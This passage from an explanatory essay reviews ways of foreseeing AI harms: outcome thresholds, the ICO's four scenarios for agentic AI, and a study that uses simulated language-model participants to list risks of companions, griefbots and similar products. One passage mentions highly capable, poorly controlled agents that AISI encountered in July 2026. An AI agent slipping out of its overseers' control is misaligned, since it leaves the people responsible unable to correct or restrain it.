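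Thresholds could cover some of the missing harms if companies applied them to outcomes instead of abilities. A company might promise to redesign a companion if more than one user in a thousand showed signs of dependence on it. OpenAI has already estimated that share for ChatGPT. For fairness, a company could set a maximum gap in error rates between groups. But both measurements need a product with users, so they would catch harm early rather than anticipate it. Consent is harder to cover, because the teacher can stop understanding what she approves without any measurable change in the agent.

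### Four futures for a regulator

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, has to deal with ordinary harms as well as severe ones, and it cannot test every agent before release. In its *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*, the ICO therefore looked for problems it might face under several different conditions.

The ICO listed trends that could affect agents, such as the cost of computing, investment, and companies' fear of being left behind. It then picked two variables, how capable agents become and how widely people use them. Each had to be uncertain, with high and low outcomes both plausible, and had to make a large difference to the regulator's work. The ICO noted that plenty of technologies never become common, although many people had told it that agents were inevitable. Combining the two variables gives four scenarios.

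| Scenario | Capability | Use | Main source of data protection problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce, simple agents | Low | Low | A few unsuitable uses, some by staff without permission |
| Just good enough to be everywhere | Low | High | Constant errors, such as sending data to the wrong person or inventing facts about people |
| Agents in waiting | High | Low | Deliberate misuse and intrusion, in rare but complicated cases |
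| Ubiquitous agents | High | High | Agents working as intended, for instance by collecting scattered facts about someone |

In these scenarios, better agents change the problem without removing it. If agents are common but poor, people need ways to correct false records and get compensation. If agents are both common and good, the records may be accurate, and the question becomes whether anyone should have been able to assemble them. A regulator that prepared only for errors would be unready for the fourth scenario. The ICO also expects mistakes in that scenario to be hard to find among so much activity, as in the teacher's case but on a national scale.

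The main weakness is in the first variable, capability, in which the ICO includes reliability and alignment. The ICO also assumes that people have become somewhat better at controlling agents in the high-capability scenarios. It accepts that these qualities may not improve together but considers a single variable good enough for its purposes. As a result, no scenario centres on highly capable, poorly controlled agents, the kind AISI encountered in July 2026. A third variable for control would have produced eight scenarios, too many for most readers, but the ICO could have replaced adoption with control for one exercise.

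### A crowd made mostly of software

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, tried to produce scenarios in bulk. They studied four products at different stages of development: a chatbot companion, already on the market; a talking toy for children, in the early stages of sale; a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, in small trials; and an app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying, which existed only as an idea.

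They used the Futures Wheel, an old brainstorming method in which participants write down what would happen if people used the product, then what each consequence would lead to, and then what would follow for society. For the griefbot, one chain might be that a widow consults the bot imitating her husband every day, she begins to ask it about money, and courts have to decide whether the company influenced her will.

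Most of the participants were simulated. Six copies of a language model went through the three rounds separately, each assigned a one-word attitude to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". The researchers ran this 30 times for each product, removed benefits and duplicates, and had 170 experts rate the 103 risks that remained. For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople used the same method, some with AI help, and found 89 risks, which another 120 experts rated. Seven senior specialists then reviewed risks from both sources and added 19 they thought were missing.

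The software found more risks that would affect society widely. Only 24 percent of one set of human suggestions were of this kind. The human experts found fewer risks, but raters judged them more likely. Laypeople raised more emotional concerns. Fröhling and colleagues recommend using software to widen the list of risks and people to judge it.

This is sensible advice, but the study measured what experts thought of the risks, not whether any of them occurred. An ethicist with little time may prefer the human list, which is shorter and contains likelier risks. The software also produces a limited range of risks. New ones became rare after about 20 runs, which shows that the model had little more to generate but not that the list was complete. It hardly ever mentioned the environment. In a pilot without the assigned attitudes, more than 90 percent of the final consequences were negative, so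 the balance of good and bad outcomes depended partly on the researchers' instructions.

Both exercises consider harms that no safety framework covers, such as false records about people or the effects of grieving with a machine, but they are much harder to score than thresholds. The ICO's four scenarios together allow for almost any outcome, and more than one can be true at once. In December 2026, programming looks like the fourth scenario, while managing a person's money is closer to the third, because agents can do much of the work but banks and cautious customers limit their use. The ICO could make its scenarios easier to check by choosing an indicator for each in advance, such as the share of complaints that involve an agent's mistake, and publishing the figures every year.
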